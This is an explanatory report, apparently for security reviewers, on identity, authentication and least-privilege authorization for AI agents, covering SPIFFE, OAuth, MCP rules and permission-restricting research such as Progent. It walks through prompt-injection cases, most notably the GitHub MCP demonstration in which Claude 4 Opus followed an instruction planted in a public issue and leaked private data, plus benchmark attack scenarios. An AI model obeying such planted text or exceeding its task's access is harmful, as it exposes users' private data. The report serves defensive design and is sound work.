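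Workload identity avoids storing a long-lived secret on the machine. A workload is a running program, and SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving workloads cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE, software that implements it, as one way to identify and authenticate agents. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine. The component checks properties of the process, such as the account it runs under and the software image it started from, against rules an administrator has registered. If they match, it issues a short-lived certificate or token. The rules must be narrow, because a rule that matches every program on a machine gives them all the same identity. SPIFFE's tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

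| Method | What a thief needs | What the reviewer should ask to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared API key | A copy of the key from any agent, file or log that contains it | Every place that stores the key, every agent that uses it, and the date of the last replacement |
| Bearer token | A copy of the access token before it expires, or a usable refresh token | The scope, the lifetimes of both tokens, and who can read the storage |
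| Token bound to a private key | The token and the ability to sign with the key | A test call that fails after the tester copies the token to another machine |
| Mutual TLS | The ability to sign with the certificate's private key | A connection that fails without a certificate, and a call around the proxy that also fails |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | A program that satisfies the agent's registration rule, control of the machine, or a current credential | The registration rules, and a failed attempt by a neighbouring program to get the agent's identity |

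These methods can be combined. For example, the reporting assistant could use a SPIFFE certificate to authenticate to the token server, which then issues a key-bound token for the record store.

### What one stolen token exposes

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that use the same five systems: email, files, customer records, support tickets and accounts. The agents share one bearer token, which is valid for 90 days. On day 10, a thief finds it in a log file. The thief can use all five systems from any computer for the remaining 80 days, unless somebody notices and revokes the token.

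The thief is hard to notice because the services record the same identity for the thief and all 20 agents. Revoking the token would also stop every agent, so the security team may wait until it has a replacement ready.

In the alternative design, each agent has its own private key and requests a separate token for each system. Each token lasts 15 minutes. The table compares the worst cases.

| What the thief has | Systems exposed | Duration without detection | Agents affected by revocation |
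| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shared 90-day token | 5 | Up to 90 days | 20 |
| A 15-minute token without its key | 0 | None | 1 |
| A 15-minute token and its key | 1 | Up to 15 minutes | 1 |
| Control of one agent's machine | 5 | Until the thief loses control | 1 |

The shared token opens five systems for 90 days, while a 15-minute token stolen with its key opens one system for 15 minutes. Multiplying systems by time makes the shared token's exposure 43,200 times as large. That ratio overstates the benefit of the shorter token, because a script can copy a lot of data in 15 minutes, and a query like the one for 10,000 support cases might need much less time. Limits on what the token can read and how many records it can export therefore still matter.

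The third row also assumes that the key alone isn't enough to obtain another token. If the token server renews tokens for anyone who can sign with the key, the thief can keep renewing them and request tokens for the other four systems too. An unprotected refresh token causes the same problem. The reviewer should ask both how long an agent's current token lasts and what the agent must present to get the next one.

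An intruder who controls the agent's machine gets access to all five systems under either design. The main benefit of separate identities is that the security team can tell which agent to stop and can leave the other 19 running.

The safer design is harder to operate. Twenty agents with five tokens each need 100 valid tokens at a time, and replacing them every 15 minutes means issuing 9,600 a day. If the token server fails, every agent loses its access within 15 minutes. Engineers may be tempted to keep a long-lived token for such emergencies, which would bring back the original risk, so the review should check for one.

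### Separate identities, a registry and short-lived credentials

The joint guidance recommends a separate identity for each agent, a trusted registry that operators reconcile with the agents actually running, and short-lived credentials.

An agent should have its own identity rather than share a key with other agents or log in as an employee. NIST says that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, and that an agent on an employee's laptop often runs under the employee's account. The log then shows that the employee opened a file when the agent did. Without a separate identity, the service cannot detect that an agent is involved, though having one does not settle whose permissions the agent should use.

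Drift already had its own identity in customers' Salesforce accounts. This did nothing to stop the thief, but it helped afterwards because investigators could tell customers to examine the activity of the Drift connection user. The thief had deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs were intact.

For short-lived agents, it may be unclear what counts as one agent. If a company starts the reporting assistant 50 times a day, the assistant could have one identity or 50. Booth and colleagues ask whether identity information should be fixed or depend on the task. A workable compromise is to give the assistant a fixed name and each run a separate number, so that the policy can refer to the name and an investigator can find the run.

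Checking the registry requires at least three lists: the registered agents, the running agents, and the credentials that services still accept. Suppose a company has registered 20 agents, its servers are running 21, and services accept credentials for 23. Somebody has started one agent without registering it. The two extra credentials probably belong to agents that no longer run, and their theft could go unnoticed because no one expects them to be used.

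An outside supplier's agent, such as Drift, doesn't run on the company's servers. It appears only in the list of credentials, so that list has to include the third-party apps connected to services like Salesforce. Removing unneeded connections can limit the risk, as an advisory by the security company Sophos (2025) illustrates. Secureworks, which belongs to Sophos, had shut down its Drift instance and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts from Salesforce. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to customer data.

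A registry prevents misuse only if services enforce it. A tester can try an unregistered key and also remove a registered agent to see how long its credentials keep working. If tokens last 15 minutes, they should stop working within 15 minutes of the agent's removal. Some designs go further and issue a credential only after a person approves the action.

### Does mutual TLS ensure non-repudiation?

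Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that whoever performed an action cannot credibly deny it later. It matters for payments and medical records, where two organisations may dispute what happened. Mutual TLS does not ensure non-repudiation, though reviewers may encounter the claim that it does. It authenticates a connection but does not sign the individual actions sent through it.

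Suppose the reporting assistant opens a mutual TLS connection to the mail server at 9:00. It proves its identity by signing part of the opening exchange. The two sides then agree on session keys, which both hold and use to protect the messages that follow. At 9:05, the assistant asks the server to send the September report to the auditor.

The mail server's owner can be confident that this request came through the assistant's connection but cannot prove it to anyone else. The assistant's signature covers only the opening exchange, which took place before the request existed. The session keys don't prove it either, because the server also has them and could have produced the same protected message itself. The only remaining evidence is the server's log entry, so if the company later claims that the assistant requested a different recipient, the dispute depends on whether people trust the server's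 owner.

A proxy that handles the TLS connection and combines requests from several agents weakens the evidence further, because the mail server then has only the proxy's record of which agent sent each request. If 20 agents share a certificate, even a perfect record of the connection cannot identify which one sent a request.

To provide better evidence, the assistant's software can sign each request with a private key that only the assistant can use. The signature should cover the action, all its arguments, the time and a unique number that prevents reuse. The mail server stores the signed request with its log entry, and an outside party can check it later. By default, DPoP's signed statement covers the type and address of a request but not its contents, so an attacker with access to the connection's contents could change the recipient without invalidating the statement.

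A tester can take a signed request from the log, change one character of the recipient's address and check that verification fails. The reviewer should also ask who else can use the signing key. If every platform administrator can use it, the company can plausibly blame one of them. Even with a well-protected key, the signature proves only that the assistant's software signed the request, not that the analyst wanted it. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization, as well as how to make the log tamper-proof.

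Mutual TLS is still worth requiring because it makes impersonation harder and protects requests in transit. Reviewers should record it as an authentication control and check whether another control provides non-repudiation.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's February 2026 concept paper left most of these choices open. Booth and colleagues asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether to tie its identity to particular hardware, software or an organisation. They limited the initial project to agents inside enterprises and left agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a shopper's agent visiting an online store, for a later stage.

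The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, reported over 600 formal responses in a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Some came from companies with products in this field, such as SpruceID, whose *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) describes it as a builder of digital identity infrastructure. Such companies know the technology well but have a commercial interest in which standards NIST chooses.

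In its post on identity, which drew on these comments, NIST concluded that much of the necessary technology already exists, including short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. It recommends DPoP to protect against many kinds of token theft. In October, NIST published ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so a gap found in a review may be due to the limits of available products rather than a supplier's carelessness.

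The practice guide is supposed to include working example systems built in NIST's laboratory, but it was still unfinished in November 2026. In Galluzzo's session that month, the project was described as "planned". NIST had published a summary of the comments and was reviewing further feedback on a rolling basis.

NIST's project page now uses "SI agent" where the concept paper used "AI agent". The change follows an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise historical documents. The two terms therefore refer to the same kind of system, and a reviewer searching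 for NIST's material should try both.

### A correctly identified agent can still follow an injected instruction

Suppose the reporting assistant has its own SPIFFE identity, an entry in the registry and a 15-minute token bound to its key, and it signs every request. One of the approved records contains a planted instruction to send a copy of the report to an outside address, and the model follows it.

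The mail server checks the certificate, the token and the signature, and all of them are valid because the request comes from the assistant. The attacker did not need to steal a credential. If the assistant has permission to email that address, the server sends the report, and the log accurately records that the assistant requested it.

Biometric Update reports that, according to NIST, stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Authentication only identifies the requesting agent to the policy decision point.

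## An attack demonstrated on GitHub's agent connector, 2025: whose permissions an agent uses

Once the policy decision point has identified the agent making a request, it has to determine whose permissions apply. Many agents work through their owner's account and can use everything in it. In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, showed on a test account how an outsider can exploit this. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack, which used GitHub's official MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and this one lets an agent read and change the contents of a user's GitHub account.

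### The demonstration and the response

Code repositories on GitHub can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers' test account had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal information about the supposed user. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running the Claude 4 Opus model.

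Acting as the attacker, the researchers filed an issue in the public repository containing instructions for any agent that read it. Then, acting as the user, they gave the agent a harmless request about the repository's issues. The agent read the planted instructions and followed them. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

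| | What the agent could do | What "look at the open issues" requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories | Open the public repository and the private ones | Open the public repository |
| Reading | Read issues and files | Read issues |
| Writing | Create pull requests | Nothing |

If the user had also asked the agent to fix the bugs, it would have needed to read the game's code and create pull requests. It still wouldn't have needed access to any other repository.

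The attack used no bug in the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server acts through the user's account. The attacker was allowed to file an issue, and the user was allowed to read the private repositories, so a check of only the user's permissions would have approved every call. The agent became a confused deputy, meaning that it used the user's permissions on the attacker's behalf.

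Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. It recommended continuous monitoring and limiting agents to the repositories they need. It also published a rule that allows an agent only one repository per session. The rule compares each call with earlier ones and blocks it if the owner or the repository name has changed. With this rule in place, the agent in the demonstration could still have read the planted issue, but its next call, to a private repository, would have failed. The rule would also block a legitimate task that involves two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it had a commercial interest in this solution.

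A commenter in the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out a simpler measure that already existed, GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to a single repository. Such a token would have kept the agent from reading the private data, though the planted text could still have led it to create a misleading pull request in the public repository. Invariant Labs objects that permissions tied to tokens are often too rigid. A developer who works on many projects would have to keep changing tokens, and would probably end up creating one that covers everything.

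Approving each action would also have helped. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation by default, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow".

A single demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Newer models may well ignore this particular text. Still, the agent had far more access than its task required, and a reviewer could have seen that without running the model.

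### What a clear permission grant contains

"Access to repositories" is a typical vague grant that omits almost everything a reviewer would have needed to know in the demonstration. A clear grant specifies the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the resource, the purpose, the expiry and who may pass the permission on. The table shows the vague grant rewritten for an invented agent that sorts bug reports.

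| Element | "Access to repositories" | Rewritten grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Whatever program has the token | `issue-sorter` |
| Person it acts for | Not stated | Keller, who maintains the game |
| Action | Anything the account can do | Read issues and comments |
| Resource | Every repository in the account | The repository `game-client` |
| Purpose | Not stated | Sort the open bugs for the September release |
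| Expiry | When somebody remembers to revoke it | 17:00 today, or when the task ends if that is earlier |
| Passing it on | Not stated | Not allowed |

The most important parts of a permission are the action it allows and the resource it covers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend defining access by the allowed operations, such as read-only access to certain rows of a table, as well as by the tool or data set. When an action sends something out, such as a report, the permission also has to name the recipient.

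Purpose is the hardest element to enforce, because GitHub has no way to check why an agent is reading an issue. It is still worth recording, because the policy decision point can link it to a task number and refuse calls once that task is closed. An investigator can also compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes delegations with further conditions, which apply only inside the corporate network or only after several people have agreed. It also describes full delegation, where the agent can do whatever the user can. The agent in the GitHub demonstration effectively had full delegation, although nobody had written that down as a decision.

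An approval is different from a grant. Zhou and Zhang use "approval" to mean a person's explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. Keller's approval to create one pull request shouldn't give `issue-sorter` a standing right to create more.

### Effective permission: user, agent and task

An agent's effective permission is what remains after applying three limits:

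effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The rule in ASD's manual combines the user's permissions with the agent's permissions for the task. This version extends it by separating the agent's general grant from the needs of the current task, which is useful because an agent usually keeps its grant for months while its tasks change every hour.

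Suppose a developer can read 40 repositories at her company. Her coding agent has a grant for ten of them. She asks it why a test is failing in `billing`, one of the ten.

| Limits that the system enforces | Repositories the agent can read |
| --- | --- |
| The user's permissions | 40 |
| The user's permissions and the agent's grant | 10 |
| The user's permissions, the agent's grant and the task's needs | 1 |

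If the agent reads a planted instruction, it can disclose code from 40 repositories with the permissions in the first row, and from one with those in the last row. The limits don't make the model less likely to follow the instruction.

Suppose the agent serves a whole team, and the developer can't read two of the ten repositories in its grant. When the agent works for her, it can read only the eight that both of them can read. A task in one of the other two should fail, even though the agent could do it for a colleague who has access to it. A task in one of the 32 other repositories she can read should also fail, because the agent has no grant there. The agent can request a wider grant, but it must not use her account instead.

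The software has to check each action together with the resource it applies to. Suppose an agent may read `billing` and write to `docs`. If the software stores these permissions as separate lists of actions (read, write) and repositories (`billing`, `docs`), it will also allow the agent to write to `billing`. A tester can check for this by trying the combinations that nobody intended to grant.

What the task needs is less obvious than the other two sets, because it depends on how the agent does the task. The coding agent might read the failing test in `billing`, or it might send all ten repositories to a hosted search service. The search plan really does require access to all ten, but the task doesn't. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with choosing a plan. If G is the current grant and A(π) is the access that plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan that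 is good enough and satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

The plan requires only permissions that have already been granted. If no such plan exists, the system can ask for a specific additional permission or deliver a reduced result.

An agent may discover only partway through a task that it needs more access, for example because the failing test depends on a shared library in another repository. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. The decision to approve that request must not depend solely on the model, which may by then have read an attacker's text. The coding agent could request access to the library, and the policy decision point could check a trusted list of the project's dependencies before granting it.

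The result also has to change when one of the sets changes. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can view a folder only while Bob has access to it, his delegation is valid and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that owns the folder. Once any of these conditions fails, the intersection is empty and the agent loses access.

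### Each delegation may only narrow the grant

When an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the second grant must fit inside the first, and so on along the chain:

G₃ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁

For example, the coding agent may read `billing` until 17:00 and delegate once. It asks a log-reading agent for help and lets it read the test log folder until 15:00, but not delegate further. If the log-reading agent asks for the source code, the repository server should refuse, even though the coding agent could read it. Tomašev and colleagues require this narrowing so that a compromise at the end of a chain does not spread through the whole system. They also propose separate rules on which permissions an agent may give to others, because an agent that can use a permission competently may still judge poorly whom to trust with it.

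Narrowing is easy to overlook when the second agent has permissions of its own. Zhou and Zhang, like Surapani and colleagues, treat delegation as a boundary where limits can disappear. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. To prevent this, the finance agent must be limited to permissions that it holds and that the incoming grant also includes. The grant covers reading invoices but not paying them, so the payment would fail.

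Some tokens, such as macaroons, let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. The coding agent could limit a macaroon to a folder, a deadline and a maximum number of uses before passing it on. This only works if the receiving service can interpret the restrictions.

Narrowing each agent's permissions, even perfectly, does not limit what the agents do in total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item. Together they buy two, though neither exceeds its own permission. The agents need a shared record of how much of the limit remains, and the system has to check and reserve the remaining amount in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot reserve the same item. The same record can prevent a duplicate purchase when an agent repeats a request after a timeout.

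A reviewer can test a chain by asking the last agent to do something that only the first may do. The reviewer can also revoke the first grant while the last agent is working and check whether that agent's next call fails.

### How OAuth tokens carry these limits

An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. Suppose the developer has signed in and the coding agent has a token that represents her. The agent sends this token and proof of its own identity to the authorization server, which issues tokens. It asks for a new token for the repository server with permission to read. If company policy allows this, the new token identifies the developer and names the agent as the party acting for her. It also specifies the intended recipient, called the audience, a scope and an expiry time.

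The repository server now receives both names. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls for this kind of "on-behalf-of" delegation instead of letting agents act indistinguishably from their users. But token exchange provides only the format. The authorization server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one, so the reviewer should compare an actual pair of tokens.

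The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the rules for agents that connect to tools through MCP. It is part of the 28 July 2026 revision, which was current as of September according to WorkOS (2026), a supplier of login software. The agent's software, the MCP client, must name the MCP server it wants to use when it requests a token. That server must reject any token that was not issued for it, so a token for the calendar server will not work on the repository server. The reviewer can test this by presenting one server's token to the other.

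These rules apply only to MCP servers reached over HTTP, and the protocol makes authorization optional. A server that runs as a local program and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment. A reviewer therefore can't infer an agent's permissions from the fact that it uses MCP, and has to find out how each server is connected and which credential it holds.

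An agent can also gain scopes while it works. Suppose the coding agent has a token with the scope `files:read` and tries to change a file. The server should reject the call and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The client then requests a new token that combines the old and new scopes, so that it keeps the access it needs for other operations. This process, called step-up authorization, lets an agent start with little access. But the combined token may still allow writing after the task that needed it is finished. The reviewer should check who approves each added scope and whether the agent returns to the smaller token when a new task begins.

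An agent can also request more permissions than it needs when it first connects. If the server does not specify which scopes are needed, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but if a supplier has put every available scope on it, the agent will request them all.

### Why MCP forbids passing a token through

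An MCP server often has to call another service, as GitHub's server does when it calls GitHub's own interface. Forwarding the token it received from the client is convenient, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* treats this as a design to avoid when the server hasn't validated that the token was issued for the MCP server. It calls this "token passthrough".

Suppose an MCP server for project planning accepts tokens that are valid at the company's file store and forwards them there. Anyone who steals a file-store token elsewhere can then use it at the planning server too. An intruder who takes over the planning server can collect tokens that work directly at the file store, bypassing the planning server's limits. The file store may also treat the request as already checked elsewhere, and its log may not show that the planning server was involved.

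The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the server to use a separate token for the second service, issued by that service's own authorization server. This separates the two connections, but the second token can still allow more access than the first. For example, the planning server might accept a token that covers one project and then call the file store with a token that covers the whole company. Only the planning server's own code would then prevent access to the rest of the company's files.

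The blogger peteski22 (2025), in *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, complained that the June 2025 version forbade passthrough without providing a standard way to authenticate to the second service, so even official servers could not follow the advice. South likewise wrote in October 2025 that getting the second token often relied on custom code. The July 2026 revision permits the server to act as an OAuth client of the second service but does not require it. The reviewer should therefore ask how each MCP server gets the second token, what that token can do and whether it represents the user or a shared account.

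### What ordinary scopes cannot express

An ordinary scope cannot express most of the rewritten grant for `issue-sorter`. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the task, the recipient, the permitted content or the chain of delegation. Other parts of the token can carry the user, the agent and the expiry, but the remaining limits have no effect unless the system enforces them elsewhere.

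Zhou and Zhang illustrate the loss with a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential with general permission to send email. If the agent tries to send the summary to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and sends it. Every component has done its job, but the limit to Alice disappeared when the system turned the grant into a credential. The requirement can be written as

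effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the grant permits

Here the controls allow an email to Bob and the grant does not, so the controls don't meet the requirement. A reviewer can test for this by taking a few grants, listing what the resulting credentials allow, and looking for anything the grants don't cover. If the controls are narrower than the grant, the agent may be unable to finish its work, but it cannot exceed its authority.

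A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the short label with a structured description of the access, which can identify an individual transaction. The description could include Alice's address, but the mail service would have to interpret and enforce it. If it can't, the policy decision point has to check the recipient before the call leaves the company's systems.

### Permissions that are unsafe in combination

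Each permission in the GitHub demonstration is reasonable for some agent. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, one that works on a company's code has to read private repositories, and one that fixes bugs has to create pull requests. A reviewer who considers these permissions one at a time could approve them all.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. When an agent has all three, a stranger can write text that directs it to find the private data and send it to a place the stranger chooses, and removing any one of the three prevents the attack.

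Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must not operate without supervision, either through a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also covers changes such as deleting a file. An attacker may be satisfied with causing damage even if no data leaves the company.

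The GitHub agent could have satisfied the rule in three ways. It could have read only issues written by trusted colleagues, which would have removed A but made it useless for public bug reports. It could have used a token for the public repository alone, which would have removed B. Or it could have kept its access to all repositories and waited for a person to approve each pull request, which would have restricted C. Removing B would interfere least with the work of an agent that looks after one public project.

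Counting properties requires some judgement. The reporting assistant seems to have all three properties, because it reads confidential records, sends email, and may encounter a supplier's text in an approved record. But if the mail gateway allows email only to the auditor's address, Meta would treat property C as controlled, since its email example allows messages to trusted recipients.

The definition of a session also matters. Meta assumes that a new session starts with a fresh context window, with no earlier text in the model's input. An agent with a memory can break this assumption if it saves a planted instruction on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, when it has access to private data. Several agents can also have the three properties between them. A web-reading agent with A might pass its notes to a finance agent with B and C, and both would appear to follow the rule if reviewed separately.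 Reviewers have to count the properties across every agent and memory store that the text can reach.

Even a safe count does not rule out every problem with combined access. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that combines a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers relationships that no single source disclosed, with no attacker involved and every read permitted. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

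The main objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search the user's mailbox and send replies. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, complains that Meta's alternatives either limit what the agent can do or shift the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta expects the rule to fit some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective, and acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

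The objection shows that the rule has serious drawbacks, but not that an agent with all three properties is safe without it. Some tasks can also be divided so that no session needs all three. The email assistant could answer a stranger's question about opening hours in a session that contains only that message and public information. Another session could search the whole mailbox and draft a reply for the user to check. A rule that lets the assistant search the mailbox and then reply freely to whoever wrote to it would not work, because the sender may be the attacker.

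## Experiments that restrict an agent's permissions

In February 2026, NIST asked how to set least privilege for an unpredictable agent. Researchers were already testing systems that work out the permissions for each task from the user's request, the agent's plan or the results so far, instead of relying on a complete list written in advance.

Restricting an agent's permissions can block attacks, but restricting them too much stops the agent from doing its job, so the experiments have to measure both effects.

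### The usual experiment

Researchers give an agent office-like tasks, plant instructions in some of the material it reads, and count how many tasks it completes and how many attacks succeed. They usually use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. It was published with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of unread emails forwarded to a team lead, while the attacker wants calendar entries sent to an outside server. The attacker's text is placed where untrusted text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved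 the money, so the score doesn't depend on a model's grading.

The main results are the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of cases where the attacker achieves their goal. Readers need both to judge a system, because one that blocked every call would stop all the attacks but complete almost no tasks.

The defences tested in 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. One repeated the user's request after every tool result. Another put markers around tool results and told the model to ignore instructions inside them. A third used a classifier to detect injected text. The tool filter was the closest to a permission system. A model chose the tools that a task needed, and the software removed the rest before the agent started. The filter did not check the arguments passed to those tools, so an agent that needed to email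 one colleague could email anybody. The benchmark's paper describes its attacks and defences as relatively simple.

### A Progent rule worked by hand

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing check on arguments. The software sits between the agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool and sets conditions on their arguments. It can also specify what happens when a call is blocked, such as asking the user or returning an error message to the agent.

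In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, `alice`. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. By then, Progent's only rule for sending anything is

`allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }`

The table applies this rule to the two calls from the example and to two others.

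| Requested call | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post the summary to `alice` on Slack | The recipient matches | Allowed |
| Email the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | No rule mentions `send_email` | Blocked |
| Post the summary to `eve` on Slack | The recipient does not match | Blocked |
| Post the whole inbox to `alice` on Slack | The recipient matches, and the rule doesn't restrict the text | Allowed |

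Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. It does not use a model to make this decision, so a persuasive email cannot change it.

However, a language model writes the rules. It produces the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. In the example, that policy allows only a search for the to-do email. Once the agent has read the to-do list, the model proposes also allowing the tools that read recent emails, look up the Slack account and post a message. After the lookup, it proposes allowing Slack messages only to `alice`.

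A separate program checks each proposal. It uses an SMT solver, software that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may allow the same calls or fewer. If it allows any call that was previously blocked, the update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it only swaps one permitted recipient for another. If the planted email causes the model to add `send_email`, the solver detects the expansion.

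The solver can detect that permissions have grown, but not whether they should have. The legitimate to-do list also requires new tools, and it reaches the agent in the same way as the planted instruction. Rejecting every expansion would stop both the attack and the user's task, so a person or another mechanism still has to distinguish legitimate expansions from malicious ones.

### Attack success and task completion with Progent

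Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on the ten scenarios of ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies.

| Benchmark and configuration | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, first policy only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, all updates accepted automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
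| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, model-written policies | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by people | 70.3% | 0% |

Accepting every update worked better than keeping the first policy, probably because many updates narrow the permissions. In the example, only the lookup made it possible to limit Slack messages to one recipient.

Shi and colleagues report that task completion held up on AgentDojo, with and without attacks, and stayed close to the unprotected agent's level on ASB. They describe a marginal reduction with some other models. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), who present a competing system in *AgenTRIM*, see "a clear utility degradation" in results published for an earlier version of Progent. A reviewer who needs to know how much work a restricted agent will still finish therefore has to measure it.

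The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% is also weak evidence about current agents, because it was measured with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, followed the planted instructions in only 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent still blocked most of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the model resisted many others without it.

The 1.0% result was measured without Progent's strongest protection, the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. The experiment accepted every update to simulate a careless user, so the solver never stopped an expansion. The result therefore shows that these attacks rarely fooled the policy-writing model. The guarantee follows from the design if the software is correct, but this experiment didn't test it.

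Two choices limit what the AgentDojo test can show about least privilege. The researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the results are mostly about actions that send or change something. They also left out two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a particular hotel. Booking a hotel is within the agent's permissions, and Progent isn't designed to detect a bad choice between permitted options. A company that deploys a travel agent would still have to deal with these attacks.

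### Other ways to derive permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, let an optimisation program choose the permissions and the user approve them. The agent starts with none and submits a plan of its tool calls. The program then looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with every planned call covered by a chosen scope

Here x(v) is 1 if the program chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The program gives each scope a weight based on the number of functions it unlocks. The choice of scope isn't always obvious. In Google Calendar, for example, an agent can call 24 of the 37 functions under more than one scope.

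Suppose a plan only needs to read one event, and either of two scopes would allow this. One scope also unlocks four other reading functions, while the other also unlocks four functions that delete things. Both scopes have a cost of 5, so the program's cost rule does not favor the safer one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-cost solution is unique. Developers can replace the cost rule, and a reviewer should probably ask for one that assigns deletion a higher cost than reading.

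Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They measured how small the permissions were, how much delay the system added and how often it asked the user, but not attack success. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. These figures use MiniScope's own definition of the smallest set, but they are a reason to check any policy written by a model.

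By default, Betser and colleagues' AgenTRIM classifies read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. When the agent requests only low-risk tools, it keeps access to all low-risk tools. When it requests only high-risk tools, it gets just the ones it asked for, and a second model approves or rejects each call. If it requests both kinds at once, AgenTRIM makes only the low-risk tools available and leaves the high-risk ones for a later step.

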